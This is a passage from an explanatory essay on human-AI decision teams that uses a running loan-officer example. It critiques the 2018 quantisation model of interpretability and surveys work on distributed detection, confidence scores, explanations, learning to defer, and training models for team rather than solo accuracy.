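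A simpler argument supports a slightly weaker version of the third theorem. A person who receives a finer message can ignore the extra detail by treating two levels as one. An ideal person therefore cannot do worse with the finer message, even on a single decision.

However, the person may do no better. Suppose the black box splits its "yes" into a strong "yes" with a ratio of 5 and a weak one with a ratio of 3. The contrary cue, at 2.33, is too weak to overturn either, so the officer makes the same decisions as before and team accuracy stays at 80 per cent. An extra level raises team accuracy only if it changes some of the person's decisions.

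The last two rows of the table show a case the theorem does cover. They describe the same machine with the same observation, once with three levels and once with two. Merging "unsure" into "no" leaves solo accuracy at 75 per cent but lowers team accuracy from 81 to 75.5 per cent, because the officer can no longer tell weak refusals from strong ones. The merged "no" has a ratio of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, so a favourable cue just outweighs it (0.44 × 2.33 = 1.04). The officer then rightly lends to some applicants the machine would have rated "unsure", but also lends to some it had correctly given a firm "no".

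The comparison between the first two rows goes beyond the theorem. Varshney and colleagues assume that the interpretable model has the same observation as the black box and uses it equally well, so the machine loses no accuracy by being interpretable. They acknowledge that this need not hold when a model learns from limited data. Their proof therefore cannot show that a less accurate interpretable model makes a better team. The example shows that this is possible, and the formula u × (r − 0.5) gives the loss of solo accuracy that the officer's cue could offset in such cases.

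### Distributed detection

The 2018 model comes from distributed detection, the theory of how separate sensors should report to one another or to a centre that makes a decision. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) traces the theory's origins to military surveillance. Several radars may watch for the same aircraft, but sending all their raw data to one place takes a lot of communication capacity, so each radar sends a compressed report. The centre loses some accuracy as a result, though the loss can be small if the radars compress their data well.

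Sensor networks can be laid out in several ways. In a parallel network, every sensor reports to a centre. In a tandem network, the first sensor reports to the second, which combines the report with its own observation and passes the result on, and so on until the last sensor decides. Varshney and colleagues model the human-machine team as a tandem network of two, with the machine first and the person last.

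Viswanathan and Varshney explain why two sensors in tandem are at least as accurate as two sensors that report to a centre with no observation of its own. The second sensor can work out the report it would have sent and apply the centre's rule to both reports itself. Likewise, a loan officer who sees the model's output can make any decision that a manager could make from separate reports by the model and the officer.

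Robert Tenney and Nils Sandell began the mathematical study of such networks in 1981. They showed that when observations are independent given the answer, each sensor only needs to compare a likelihood ratio with fixed thresholds. Varshney and colleagues' machine works this way. Finding the best thresholds is harder, because the best rule for one sensor depends on the rules the others use.

Tsitsiklis warns in *Decentralized Detection* against reading a sensor's message as its best guess at the answer. The messages that minimise the centre's errors may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". The bank's clear model is a mild example. It gives no answer for 30 per cent of applicants, so a designer who judged it by its accuracy without the officer would reject it, but it leaves the officer to decide the cases where the interview is most useful.

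Engineers knew well before 2018 that more detailed messages help. Tarighati and Jaldén (2014), in *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions*, cite an earlier study of two sensors in which accuracy improved significantly when the first sensor could send four messages instead of two. They distinguish hard decisions, which give only a verdict, from soft decisions, which also indicate how strong the evidence is.

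They then designed longer chains, with up to 20 sensors that each received the same signal with different random noise. Their algorithm improved one sensor's rule at a time, while the last sensor always made the best use of the information it received. In their simulations, chains with richer messages made significantly fewer errors than the best possible chain limited to yes-or-no messages. These are calculations for ideal sensors, so they support the mathematics of the 2018 model but not its description of people.

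Suppose each member of a long chain has a cue no stronger than the loan officer's and can pass on only "yes" or "no". Tsitsiklis reports that the last member's error then stays above some fixed level, however many members the chain has. Tarighati and Jaldén recount a later result that with three possible messages, a long enough chain can bring the error as close to zero as the designer wants. The third message lets members pass on evidence that is too weak to change the verdict by itself. A team of one person and one machine is far too short a chain for this result to apply, but the result shows that a yes-or-no verdict can leave out a lot of useful information.

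In this theory, giving the final decision to the more accurate sensor is not always best. Some researchers had conjectured that it was, but Tsitsiklis describes a counterexample in which the better order depends on how common each answer is.

Varshney and colleagues note that people have raised the same question about humans and AI, and quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that the two can be combined "provided the machine has the last word". The order makes no difference in the bank's example. If the officer reported the cue to the clear model and the model used it to settle the unsure cases, the result would still be 81 per cent.

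A third message can also mean that nobody should decide yet. In *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (Akofor, 2026), two sensors work in tandem, and each can output "yes", "no" or "keep sampling". The aim is to use as few observations as possible while keeping both kinds of error below set limits. The bank could treat "unsure" this way and ask the applicant for another document before the officer decides. In the 2018 model the person has to decide at once, so the value of "unsure" depends entirely on what the person already knows.

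## What is missed when interpretability is treated as a quantised score

A black box can also report its uncertainty. Most black boxes compute a probability before they give a verdict, and a bank can show the loan officer that probability as one of a few broad levels. With three or more levels, the black box would count as interpretable under the 2018 definition. Varshney and colleagues say that a richer theory is needed to distinguish it from a model that a person can follow.

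Suppose the black box that is right 80 per cent of the time reports four levels instead of two. The officer's cue is still right 70 per cent of the time, so it multiplies or divides the likelihood ratio by 2.33.

| Black box's output | Frequency among people who would repay | Frequency among people who would default | Likelihood ratio | Ideal decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm "yes" | 50% | 5% | 10 | lend |
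| Weak "yes" | 30% | 15% | 2 | follow the cue |
| Weak "no" | 15% | 30% | 1/2 | follow the cue |
| Firm "no" | 5% | 50% | 1/10 | refuse |

The cue decides the middle two levels, which cover 45 per cent of applicants, so the team's accuracy is

0.50 + 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.815.

This is better than the 81 per cent the officer reached with the clear model, although nobody can follow how the black box computes its levels. The bank gained 1.5 points by showing more of the score, without making the model more readable. The 2018 theorem therefore compares a model whose output leaves out its confidence with one whose output includes it. That gives the bank a good reason to ask for confidence scores, but no reason to prefer a rule list to a forest that supplies them.

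### What extra levels do for a single decision

Extra levels help only when they change some of the officer's decisions. If the cue is right only 60 per cent of the time, its likelihood ratio is 1.5, which is too weak to overturn even a weak "yes". The team is then right 80 per cent of the time with either two levels or four, even though going from two to four raises the Chernoff information of the black box's message from 0.223 to 0.300.

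The 2018 proof adds the machine's Chernoff information to the person's, and another example shows how far off this can be. Suppose a machine raises an alarm for half of the people who would default and never for anyone else, while an officer is enthusiastic about half of the people who would repay and never about anyone else. Each signal alone has a Chernoff information of log 2, or 0.69. The sum is 1.39, but the true value for the pair is still 0.69. The theorem still holds because it can be proved without this addition.

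The gain from extra levels also requires more interviews. With two levels, an ideal officer never uses the interview, so the bank could cancel all of them. With four levels, the bank has to interview 450 of every 1,000 applicants to get 15 more decisions right. With the clear model, it has to interview 300 to get 10 more right. Either way, each additional correct decision takes 30 interviews. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that research on complementary performance usually ignores both the size of such gains and the resources needed to achieve them. They add that a team can become more accurate overall while its errors fall more heavily on some groups.

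### Interpretable models with fewer levels

In the 2018 model, interpretable models have more levels than black boxes, but many real interpretable models have fewer. For example, the bank's five-line rule list can give at most five probabilities, one per line, whereas an ensemble of 500 trees can give almost every applicant a different score.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) start from this opposite view in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. In their theory, each applicant has a true value, such as the chance of repaying, which depends on a list of facts. A simple model puts applicants who share certain facts in the same cell, ignoring their other facts, and gives everyone in the cell its average value. Short decision trees work this way, as do models that keep only a few variables.

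One group of applicants is disadvantaged. Applicants with the same facts have the same value whatever their group, but the advantaged group makes up a larger share of applicants at higher values. The bank lends to the highest-ranked applicants. Efficiency is the average value of the people it chooses, and equity is the disadvantaged group's share of them.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any simple model, there is another ranking of applicants that is at least as efficient and as equitable no matter how many the bank accepts, and strictly better on both measures for at least one number of acceptances.

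One of their examples, with numbers filled in, has 5,000 applicants from each group. Only people with both a steady job and a repaid earlier loan would repay a new one. In the advantaged group, 3,600 people have both and 900 have only the job. In the disadvantaged group, 100 have both and 400 have only the job. The simple model uses only the job, so it puts all 5,000 people with jobs in one cell. The bank can afford 3,700 loans and picks at random within that cell. It can improve on the simple model by ranking the 100 disadvantaged applicants with both a job and a repaid loan ahead of everyone else.

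| Ranking used for 3,700 loans | Borrowers who repay | Borrowers from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Job only | 2,738 | 370 |
| Job only, but with the 100 ranked first | 2,745 | 394 |
| Both facts, for everyone | 3,700 | 100 |

The improvement is real but tiny, and the theorem does not guarantee a larger one. The better ranking also treats the two groups differently, which discrimination law may forbid. The theorem does not show that the most detailed model is the fairest, either. Using both facts to rank everyone identifies every good borrower, but far fewer disadvantaged people get loans than under the simple ranking.

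The second theorem is more worrying for a bank. Among people with steady jobs, 80 per cent of the advantaged group would repay, but only 20 per cent of the disadvantaged group. A bank that knew both facts about an applicant would learn nothing more from their group, but one that knows only about the job can predict more accurately by marking down disadvantaged applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this incentive appears whenever a model that ignores group membership lumps together people of different value. They compare it to a college that stops reading admission essays. Disadvantaged students with excellent essays can no longer show their skill, and the college gains a reason to treat their background as a bad sign.

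No person corrects the model's output in this theory. A loan officer who asks about earlier loans in the interview could separate the people whom the model merged. An officer who learns only the applicant's group would have the same incentive to discriminate as the bank. The theory also assumes that the bank knows each cell's true average. With few past loans, splitting cells would make the estimates of those averages less reliable. Nor does the theory cover every interpretable model. A generalised additive model (GAM) that uses all the variables can give nearly every applicant a separate score.

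Finer output is better under both theories, but they differ on which models produce it. The number of levels an officer sees is a poor definition of interpretability because it depends on how the bank builds the model and how much of the output the bank displays.

### When the person and the machine share information

The original comparison between the two-level black box and the clear model depends on how well the officer judges the unsure cases. If the officer gets a share r of them right, the clear model's team beats 80 per cent only when

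0.60 + 0.30 × r > 0.80,

so r must exceed two thirds. The assumed 70 per cent barely clears this bar. It might not if the applicants who puzzle the model also puzzle the officer, for instance because both rely on the same thin work history. Suppose the cue is right 60 per cent of the time in unsure cases and 74 per cent in the rest, which still averages about 70. The clear model's team is then right 78 per cent of the time.

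The 2018 model rules this out by assuming independence. Without that assumption, an ideal officer still loses nothing from an extra level, but must know how the machine's errors relate to their own.

Confidence scores do not provide this knowledge, even when they are calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed rules for turning calibrated probabilities from a person and a machine into a yes-or-no decision. They prove that any such rule either almost always follows the same party or is sometimes less accurate than either party alone. The following example of 900 applicants illustrates the problem.

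| Machine's probability of repayment | Officer's probability of repayment | Applicants | Number who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 400 | 400 |
| 80% | 25% | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 80% | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 300 | 100 |

The machine is calibrated, since 400 of the 500 applicants it gives an 80 per cent chance of repaying do repay, as do 100 of the 400 it gives a 25 per cent chance. The officer is calibrated for the same reason. Working alone, each makes 700 correct decisions.

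Suppose the officer combines the two probabilities by multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the 2018 model. Of the applicants, 500 repay and 400 do not, so the starting odds are 1.25. A probability of 80 per cent gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2, and one of 25 per cent gives 0.267. When the two disagree, the combined odds are 1.25 × 3.2 × 0.267 = 1.07, so the officer lends. All 200 of those loans default, and the team makes 600 correct decisions. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result. An officer who knew that disagreement meant default would refuse these applicants and make 800 correct decisions. The same two scores can therefore make the team better or worse than its members, depending on what the officer knows about how the scores are related.

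People often treat overlapping evidence as if it were separate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies how this error affects people who use a machine's advice. It defines overlap as the share of the machine's information that the person already has.

Suppose an officer estimates an applicant's future income by averaging 40 equally informative clues. The machine averages 20 clues, 16 of which the officer also uses. An estimate's expected squared error shrinks as it uses more independent clues, so its accuracy can be measured by the number of independent clues that would give the same expected error. The figures below assume that the officer has no other useful information.

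| How the officer forms the estimate | Number of independent clues it is worth |
|---|---|
| Alone | 40 |
| Treats the machine's 20 clues as new | 39.1 |
| Allows for the overlap, but sees only the machine's estimate | 41.2 |
| Sees which clues the machine used and counts each one once | 44 |

In the second row, the officer counts 16 clues twice and does worse than without the machine. In the model that Amin and colleagues use, advice harms someone who double-counts only if more than half of it repeats what they already know and the machine is weak relative to them. If people keep making this mistake while machines improve, the machine alone eventually becomes more accurate than the team.

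The last two rows suggest what a readable model could add, although Amin and colleagues do not compare readable models with opaque ones. In the third row, the officer sees the machine's exact estimate, so dividing it into more levels would not help. To get the full benefit of the four new clues, the officer has to find out what went into the estimate.

### How people respond to the output

The 2018 model also assumes that the officer weighs the evidence perfectly. Suppose instead that officers always follow the two-level black box but sometimes overrule the clear model's firm answers, perhaps because they can see its reasons and think they have found a flaw. They do this in a share q of the cases where their cue disagrees with a firm answer. In 0.60 × 0.30 = 18 per cent of all applications, the clear model is right and the cue is wrong. In 0.10 × 0.70 = 7 per cent, the reverse is true. The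 team's accuracy is therefore

0.81 − 0.18q + 0.07q = 0.81 − 0.11q.

It falls below the black box's 80 per cent once q exceeds 1/11, or about 23 overruled answers in every 1,000 applications. A small amount of misplaced confidence is therefore enough to eliminate the clear model's advantage.

If officers overruled the black box equally often, its team's accuracy would be 0.80 − 0.10q, and the clear model's team would stay ahead until q reached 1, when both officers would ignore the machine. The comparison therefore depends on whether people overrule a model more often when they can read it, and on which answers they overrule. An officer who could use the model's reasons to overrule only its wrong answers would gain up to seven points.

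The machine's output may also change the officer's own judgement. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many formal models treat people's answers as independent of how a system presents its advice, although experiments show otherwise. In one experiment it cites, people did better when they learned that a machine had passed a case to them but not what it had predicted.

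That result matters for the four-level black box because a weak "yes" might influence the officer's impression of an applicant in a way that "unsure" would not. If this lowered the accuracy of the cue from 70 to 68 per cent, the black box's team would be right on 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.68 = 80.6 per cent of applications, slightly fewer than the clear model's team.

### What levels cannot carry

The 2018 model could reduce interpretability to a number of levels because of its independence assumption. Under that assumption, the officer should make the same decision for two applicants with the same likelihood ratio and the same cue, whichever facts produced the ratio. The reasons behind a score matter when the officer already knows some of those facts, as in the income example, or when the score is wrong for a particular case.

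A score can be wrong because of a faulty input. Varshney and colleagues list errors in individual variables among the things their model leaves out. Suppose clerks mistype one application in ten so badly that the machine's output has nothing to do with the applicant. With the four-level black box, the officer cannot tell which applications are affected, so the team gets only 59 per cent of them right and its overall accuracy falls from 81.5 to 79.25 per cent.

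With the clear model, the result depends on how many of the errors the officer notices. An officer who noticed none would get 56 per cent of the faulty applications right, making overall accuracy 78.5 per cent. An officer who noticed all of them and relied on the interview would get 70 per cent right, raising overall accuracy to 79.9 per cent. The clear model's team does better than the black box's if the officer notices more than about 54 per cent of the errors and raises no false alarms. A readable model might make that possible by showing that a refusal rests on an income of $400 a year, whereas a level reading "firm no" gives the officer nothing to check.

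Such mistakes are also the safest to overrule. The theorem that Peng and colleagues prove has one exception, in which a team follows one member unless the other is certain. They suggest giving one party the main responsibility for decisions and letting the other correct only obvious errors. The officer can do this only if they can see that an error is obvious.

A score can also be wrong because the case is unlike those in the training data, another possibility that Varshney and colleagues leave out. Suppose the bank starts lending to people over 70, although its records contain no borrowers of that age. Its black box might still output a firm "yes". If a GAM's age curve also showed the number of past borrowers at each age, the officer could see that the curve was based on no data for people over 70. Likewise, doctors who saw only "low risk" for an asthmatic patient could not have discovered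 the pneumonia model's error, however many levels the scale had.

Finally, the 2018 model assumes that the person and the machine are predicting the same thing. Fazelpour describes a health-care model whose designers used spending on patients as a stand-in for medical need, although spending was an especially unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients. Dividing that model's score more finely would only have given doctors a more precise estimate of spending. A readable model of spending would have had the same fault, though doctors might have spotted it more easily.

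### The value of an explanation

An ideal reasoner does not always benefit from knowing a model's reasons. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) consider someone who sees all of a model's inputs and its prediction, and who knows how these relate to the true answer. They prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction cannot improve this person's decisions, because the person could already work out anything it contains. The prediction does not help this person either, for the same reason.

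This is consistent with the income example, in which the officer lacked four of the machine's clues and did not know which ones it had used. But a loan officer often has the whole application. An explanation can then help only if the officer has not made full use of the application. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two ways this can happen. People may miss some of the information in the facts, or they may form the right beliefs and still choose badly.

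Some researchers suggest measuring how much room for improvement people have before testing an explanation on them. Their method compares the best decisions possible from the available facts with the best decisions possible from people's unaided answers. They applied it to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided answers captured only about a fifth of the useful information. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own answers lacked, and they changed accuracy by two percentage points or less.

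Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Random highlights carry no information about the review or the model, so much of the benefit of the real highlights may have come from something else, such as making people read more carefully.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of a model. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value that a machine's output adds to a person's decisions as

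R(person's decisions and machine's output) − R(person's decisions),

where R is the best average result an ideal reasoner could achieve with that information. Solo accuracy is a poor guide to this difference. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A machine detects 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people, and a doctor working from separate evidence does equally well. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. When both raise a flag, the chance is 83 per cent. The machine alone might never change a decision, but together with the doctor it could change many.

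Guo, Wu and colleagues tested their measure on 421 people who estimated house prices. Each person made 12 guesses alone and then revised them after seeing a model's predictions. The two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent. One used four facts that the participants could understand. The other used the same four plus two that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could not interpret them. By the team's measure, the second model offered more than twice as much new information.

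People gained only slightly more from the more informative model. Their errors fell by 6.24 percentage points with it and 5.96 with the other. Nearly all the difference came from participants who also saw highlights showing where the model added to what people already knew. Their errors fell by 6.94 and 5.31 points, respectively. If the groups were about equal in size, the less informative model must have helped the remaining participants slightly more. Everyone who saw the more informative model's predictions had access to the extra information, but people seem to have needed help to use it.

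The same paper's analysis of fake videos shows how far people can fall short of the ideal reasoner in the 2018 model. The machine's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15 per cent. An ideal reasoner who saw the machine's predictions would make decisions containing at least about 65 per cent, but the decisions of the people who saw them contained about 30 per cent.

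## Training a model for the team's result instead of its own accuracy

Developers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible by itself, even when a person will use its output to make the final decision. Some researchers instead train the model to improve the team's result. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that it can be worth giving up a little solo accuracy for a model that people can rely on more often.

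### When to accept a recommendation

In the 2018 quantisation model, the loan officer weighs the machine's message against a separate impression of the applicant. Bansal and colleagues consider a simpler kind of teamwork, in which the officer sees the model's answer and confidence score, then either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case from scratch. The team earns 1 point for a correct decision and loses β points for a mistake. When the officer solves a case, the team also loses λ points for the time and effort, and the officer gets a fraction *a* of those cases right.

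If the model is right with probability p, accepting its answer earns on average

p − (1 − p)β,

while solving the case earns

a − (1 − a)β − λ.

Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the lowest confidence at which the officer should accept:

c = a − λ/(1 + β).

The main experiments use a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, which describes an officer who never makes a mistake but finds every case laborious. The threshold is then 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

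When the model's confidence is below 0.75, the officer discards its answer and the team earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so the model's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team's score. Suppose model A is calibrated, and is 90 per cent sure about 400 of 1,000 applications and 70 per cent sure about the other 600. Model B is 90 per cent sure about 600 and can only guess at the other 400.

| | Model A | Model B |
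|---|---|---|
| Correct answers alone | 360 + 420 = 780 | 540 + 200 = 740 |
| Points from accepted answers | 400 × 0.8 = 320 | 600 × 0.8 = 480 |
| Points from cases the officer solves | 600 × 0.5 = 300 | 400 × 0.5 = 200 |
| Team's total | 620 | 680 |

Model B is four points less accurate, yet its team scores higher. That team makes more mistakes, 60 against 40, because the officer accepts more answers, but the bank has 200 fewer cases to work through. An officer who is always right can't become more accurate with help, so in these experiments a better team result means a better balance between mistakes and effort, not higher team accuracy.

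### What the experiments found

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial data sets and four real ones. The real ones covered German borrowers, loan applicants (from FICO), reoffending, and deaths in hospital (from a collection called MIMIC). They trained a linear model and a small neural network on each data set, once in the ordinary way and once to maximise the team's points, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data.

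They measured points, which economists call utility, in two ways. Realised utility adds up what the team would earn from its actual right and wrong decisions. Expected utility, which the new training maximises, replaces the outcome of each accepted answer with the probability that the model gave to the truth. These are the changes that the new training made to the linear models:

| Data set | Accuracy after ordinary training | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in expected utility | Change in realised utility |
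|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | 85.8% | −16.5 | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Two moons (artificial) | 88.5% | −2.0 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| MIMIC | 88.1% | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| German credit | 75.4% | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |
| FICO | 72.9% | −24.7 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |

In the constructed example, no straight line separates the two classes, so a linear model has to get some cases wrong. The new training moves these errors, as intended, to cases that the officer will solve anyway. After ordinary training, the neural network classified every case correctly, but its team earned only 0.854 points per case. This implies that the officer unnecessarily redid about 29 per cent of the cases because the network wasn't confident enough.

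In all eight comparisons on the four real data sets, a team would have earned fewer points (lower realised utility) with the model trained for the team than with the ordinary model. This was true for both linear models and neural networks. Algebra and constructed data support the main claim as a statement of what is possible, but the experiments do not show that training for the team improves decisions about real borrowers or patients.

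The way expected utility treats confidence may be part of the problem. If a share r of a group of accepted answers is right, and all have the same confidence p, then with β = 1 their average realised utility is 2r − 1, but their average expected utility is (2r − 1)(2p − 1). When 90 per cent are right, raising the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.99 lifts expected utility from 0.48 to 0.78, while the team's realised utility stays at 0.80. In this case expected utility rewards overstated confidence, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as encouraging calibrated confidence. Overstated confidence can also push doubtful cases over the threshold, so that the officer accepts them.

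The FICO result shows how misleading expected utility can be. The retrained model had low confidence in every prediction, so the officer decided every case and the team scored 0.50 points, the same as the officer alone. The ordinary model's team had a lower expected utility, 0.487, so the retraining looked like an improvement. But that team's realised utility was 0.575, so the retraining had discarded a useful model. The reoffending figures follow the same pattern.

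Bansal and colleagues suspected that training had failed to find the best model. To check, they cut each data set down to two variables and searched linear models exhaustively, but the mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the model with the highest realised utility, utility on held-out data rose by 0.007 on the reoffending data set and 0.005 on MIMIC, and fell slightly on the two credit data sets. On real data, some models may work better in a team than the most accurate model does, but the gains available here were small.

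No people took part in these experiments. The simulated officer trusts the confidence score completely and applies the threshold without error. Bansal and colleagues call for tests with human subjects.

### Errors that people can learn

People also learn when to trust a model by noticing where it goes wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with an online game. Participants on an imaginary assembly line decided whether objects were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if right and losing 16 if wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

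The computer chose at random which kinds of object were defective, so nobody could become good at the task itself, and the only useful skill was knowing when Marvin failed. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes a companion experiment in which Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time. A worker who always accepted Marvin's advice would therefore earn, on average, 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object.

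The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and varied the pattern of Marvin's errors. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also tended to be lower when the objects had more visible features. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, learned to overrule it on small red circles but mistakenly trusted it on small blue ones. The worker made most of their mistakes before about the 45th of 100 objects.

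The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected how well workers chose. In three versions, Marvin made mistakes only on objects that fitted the pattern, and failed on 100, 85 or 70 per cent of them. The share of workers making the best choice rose over time in all three, but more slowly when the errors were less consistent. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 per cent of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to half.

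The groups were small and the game was artificial. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn. The fourth version is probably the closest to lending, where noise scatters even the best model's mistakes and leaves no pattern for the loan officer to learn.

A more accurate model can also undo what people have learned. In the companion experiment, the researchers replaced Marvin halfway through 150 rounds with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. Scores rose when the new version's errors were a subset of the old version's. When it made some errors on objects that the old version had handled correctly, scores fell below the researchers' estimate of what workers would have earned without an update.

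Ordinary retraining can introduce many such errors. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict hospital deaths from 200 records and then from 5,000. Its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version was wrong on 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right. They proposed minimising

ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right,

where λ now sets how heavily new errors count. In their tests, a developer could often avoid some new errors with little loss of performance, but avoiding nearly all of them cost more.

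### Learning to defer and learning to complement

A model can also take on the job of deciding who handles a case. In learning to defer, the computer trains a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a rejector, which decides whether to pass the case to a person. The aim is to minimise

errors on cases the model keeps + errors the person makes on cases passed on.

A computer can't easily minimise a count of errors, because small adjustments to a model usually leave the count unchanged. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) therefore provides a smooth substitute and proves that it is consistent, which means roughly that minimising it with enough data leads to the best division of work.

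Suppose half of a bank's applicants are salaried and half are farmers. The officer grew up on a farm and judges 95 per cent of the farmers correctly but only 60 per cent of the salaried applicants. One model judges about 80 per cent of each group correctly. Another judges about 90 per cent of the salaried applicants and 60 per cent of the farmers correctly, so it is only 75 per cent accurate alone. If the officer handles all the farmers and the model handles the rest, the team gets 87.5 per cent of applications right with the first model and 92.5 per cent with the second.

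Researchers call it learning to complement when training pushes a model to specialise in this way. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, did it with neural networks by minimising

loss of [q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's answer] + cost × q.

Here q, between 0 and 1, is the weight the system gives to consulting the person about a case. When q is near 1, the model's answer hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates on the cases the model will have to decide.

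They tested this on recorded human answers to two tasks, classifying galaxies and detecting breast cancer that had spread, using images of lymph nodes. For comparison, they trained another model for its own accuracy and only afterwards worked out when it should consult a person. On the cancer images, 68 per cent of the pathologists' errors fell within 10 per cent of the cases. In that group, the comparison model was wrong 29 per cent of the time, while the jointly trained model made no errors. The jointly trained model made more errors than the comparison model on the other images, which the pathologists almost always got right.

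Total loss, which includes the cost of consulting people, fell by only 2 per cent overall, and the difficult group contained only about 13 of the 127 images. The galaxy task gave stronger evidence. In one family of methods, joint training reduced loss by 39 per cent for single-layer networks and 9 per cent for two-layer ones, averaged over a range of consulting costs. On one type of galaxy, the jointly trained model made more errors alone than a model trained for its own accuracy, but fewer with human help.

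Joint training helped the simpler networks most because they could not handle every case well, so it mattered more which cases they were trained to get right. Interpretable models are often similarly limited, so they might gain more from joint training than a large black box would, though Wilder and colleagues did not set out to test this.

Assigning each case entirely to the model or the person limits accuracy when each knows something the other doesn't. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates this with an artificial task that has four possible answers. Suppose two yes-or-no facts determine which of four loans is right, all combinations are equally common, and the model knows one fact and the loan officer the other. Each alone can be right only half the time. Even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would typically be right 75 per cent of the time, while pooling the two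 facts would give 100 per cent.

More recent systems combine the two answers. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups people by the mistakes they tend to make and trains a separate model for each group. A new user labels a few examples so that the system can find the best-fitting group, and that group's model then turns the user's answers into final ones. On a set of everyday photographs, this raised the average accuracy of 80 users from 83.6 to 98.9 per cent.

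The comparison with users working alone makes the combination look better than it should, because the image network alone was about 99 per cent accurate on the same photographs, less than a percentage point below the combination, according to the paper's breakdown of decisions. The users' test answers were also simulated from their known error patterns. One expert's accuracy fell from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent when combined with the network.

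### Keeping the person's trust

In these systems the machine decides either who answers or what the final answer is. When the person makes the final decision, a model that specialises in the cases the person tends to get wrong may lose their trust. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people ignore advice when they feel confident, and that each time the model contradicts them in those cases, they become less willing to take its advice when they are unsure.

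Suppose a model contradicts the officer in 30 per cent of the cases where the officer feels confident. In this theory, the officer then takes its advice in only 70 per cent of the unsure cases. If the model is right about 90 per cent of those and the officer about 60, the team gets

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

of them right, instead of the 90 per cent it could have reached with full trust.

Amin, Yin and Khanna propose switching between two models to advise a person. One imitates the person and is used when the person is likely to be confident. The other specialises in cases where the person is likely to be unsure. On a benchmark built from records of people's accuracy and confidence, the pair raised team accuracy by up to 9 per cent over a standard model, although each was less accurate than that model when used alone.

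The people in this test were again simulated. The theory also assumes that advice matching a confident person's decision does no harm, since that person would have ignored contrary advice anyway. In practice, matching advice might make a loan officer who has made a bad decision harder to correct, and an officer who found out why the advice matched might stop trusting the machine altogether.

### Why this is not a case for interpretability

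None of these methods needs an interpretable model. Wilder and colleagues used neural networks, and Pitawela and colleagues obtained similar results with several large image networks. Marvin's workers saw only its recommendations and whether they were right. A black box's errors can be easier to learn than those of a five-line rule list, for example if the black box fails only on blurred photographs and the rule list fails on borrowers who have nothing obvious in common.

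In Bansal and colleagues' results, the linear model and the neural network gave the simulated officer almost the same realised utility after ordinary training on three of the four real data sets: 0.575 and 0.574 on FICO, 0.800 and 0.799 on MIMIC, and 0.520 and 0.521 on reoffending. On German credit, the network's utility was 0.024 higher. The team lost little by using the linear model, but its simplicity could not have helped either, because the simulated officer looks only at the answer and the confidence score.

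All this work supports the claim that a model's own accuracy is the wrong training target if the model advises people. The separate claim that interpretability helps needs evidence that people who understand how a model works are better at telling when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that an explanation of how a system works may not reveal when it will fail, and that checking the explanation can take as long as solving the case.

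## Controlled experiments with people who decide with a model's help

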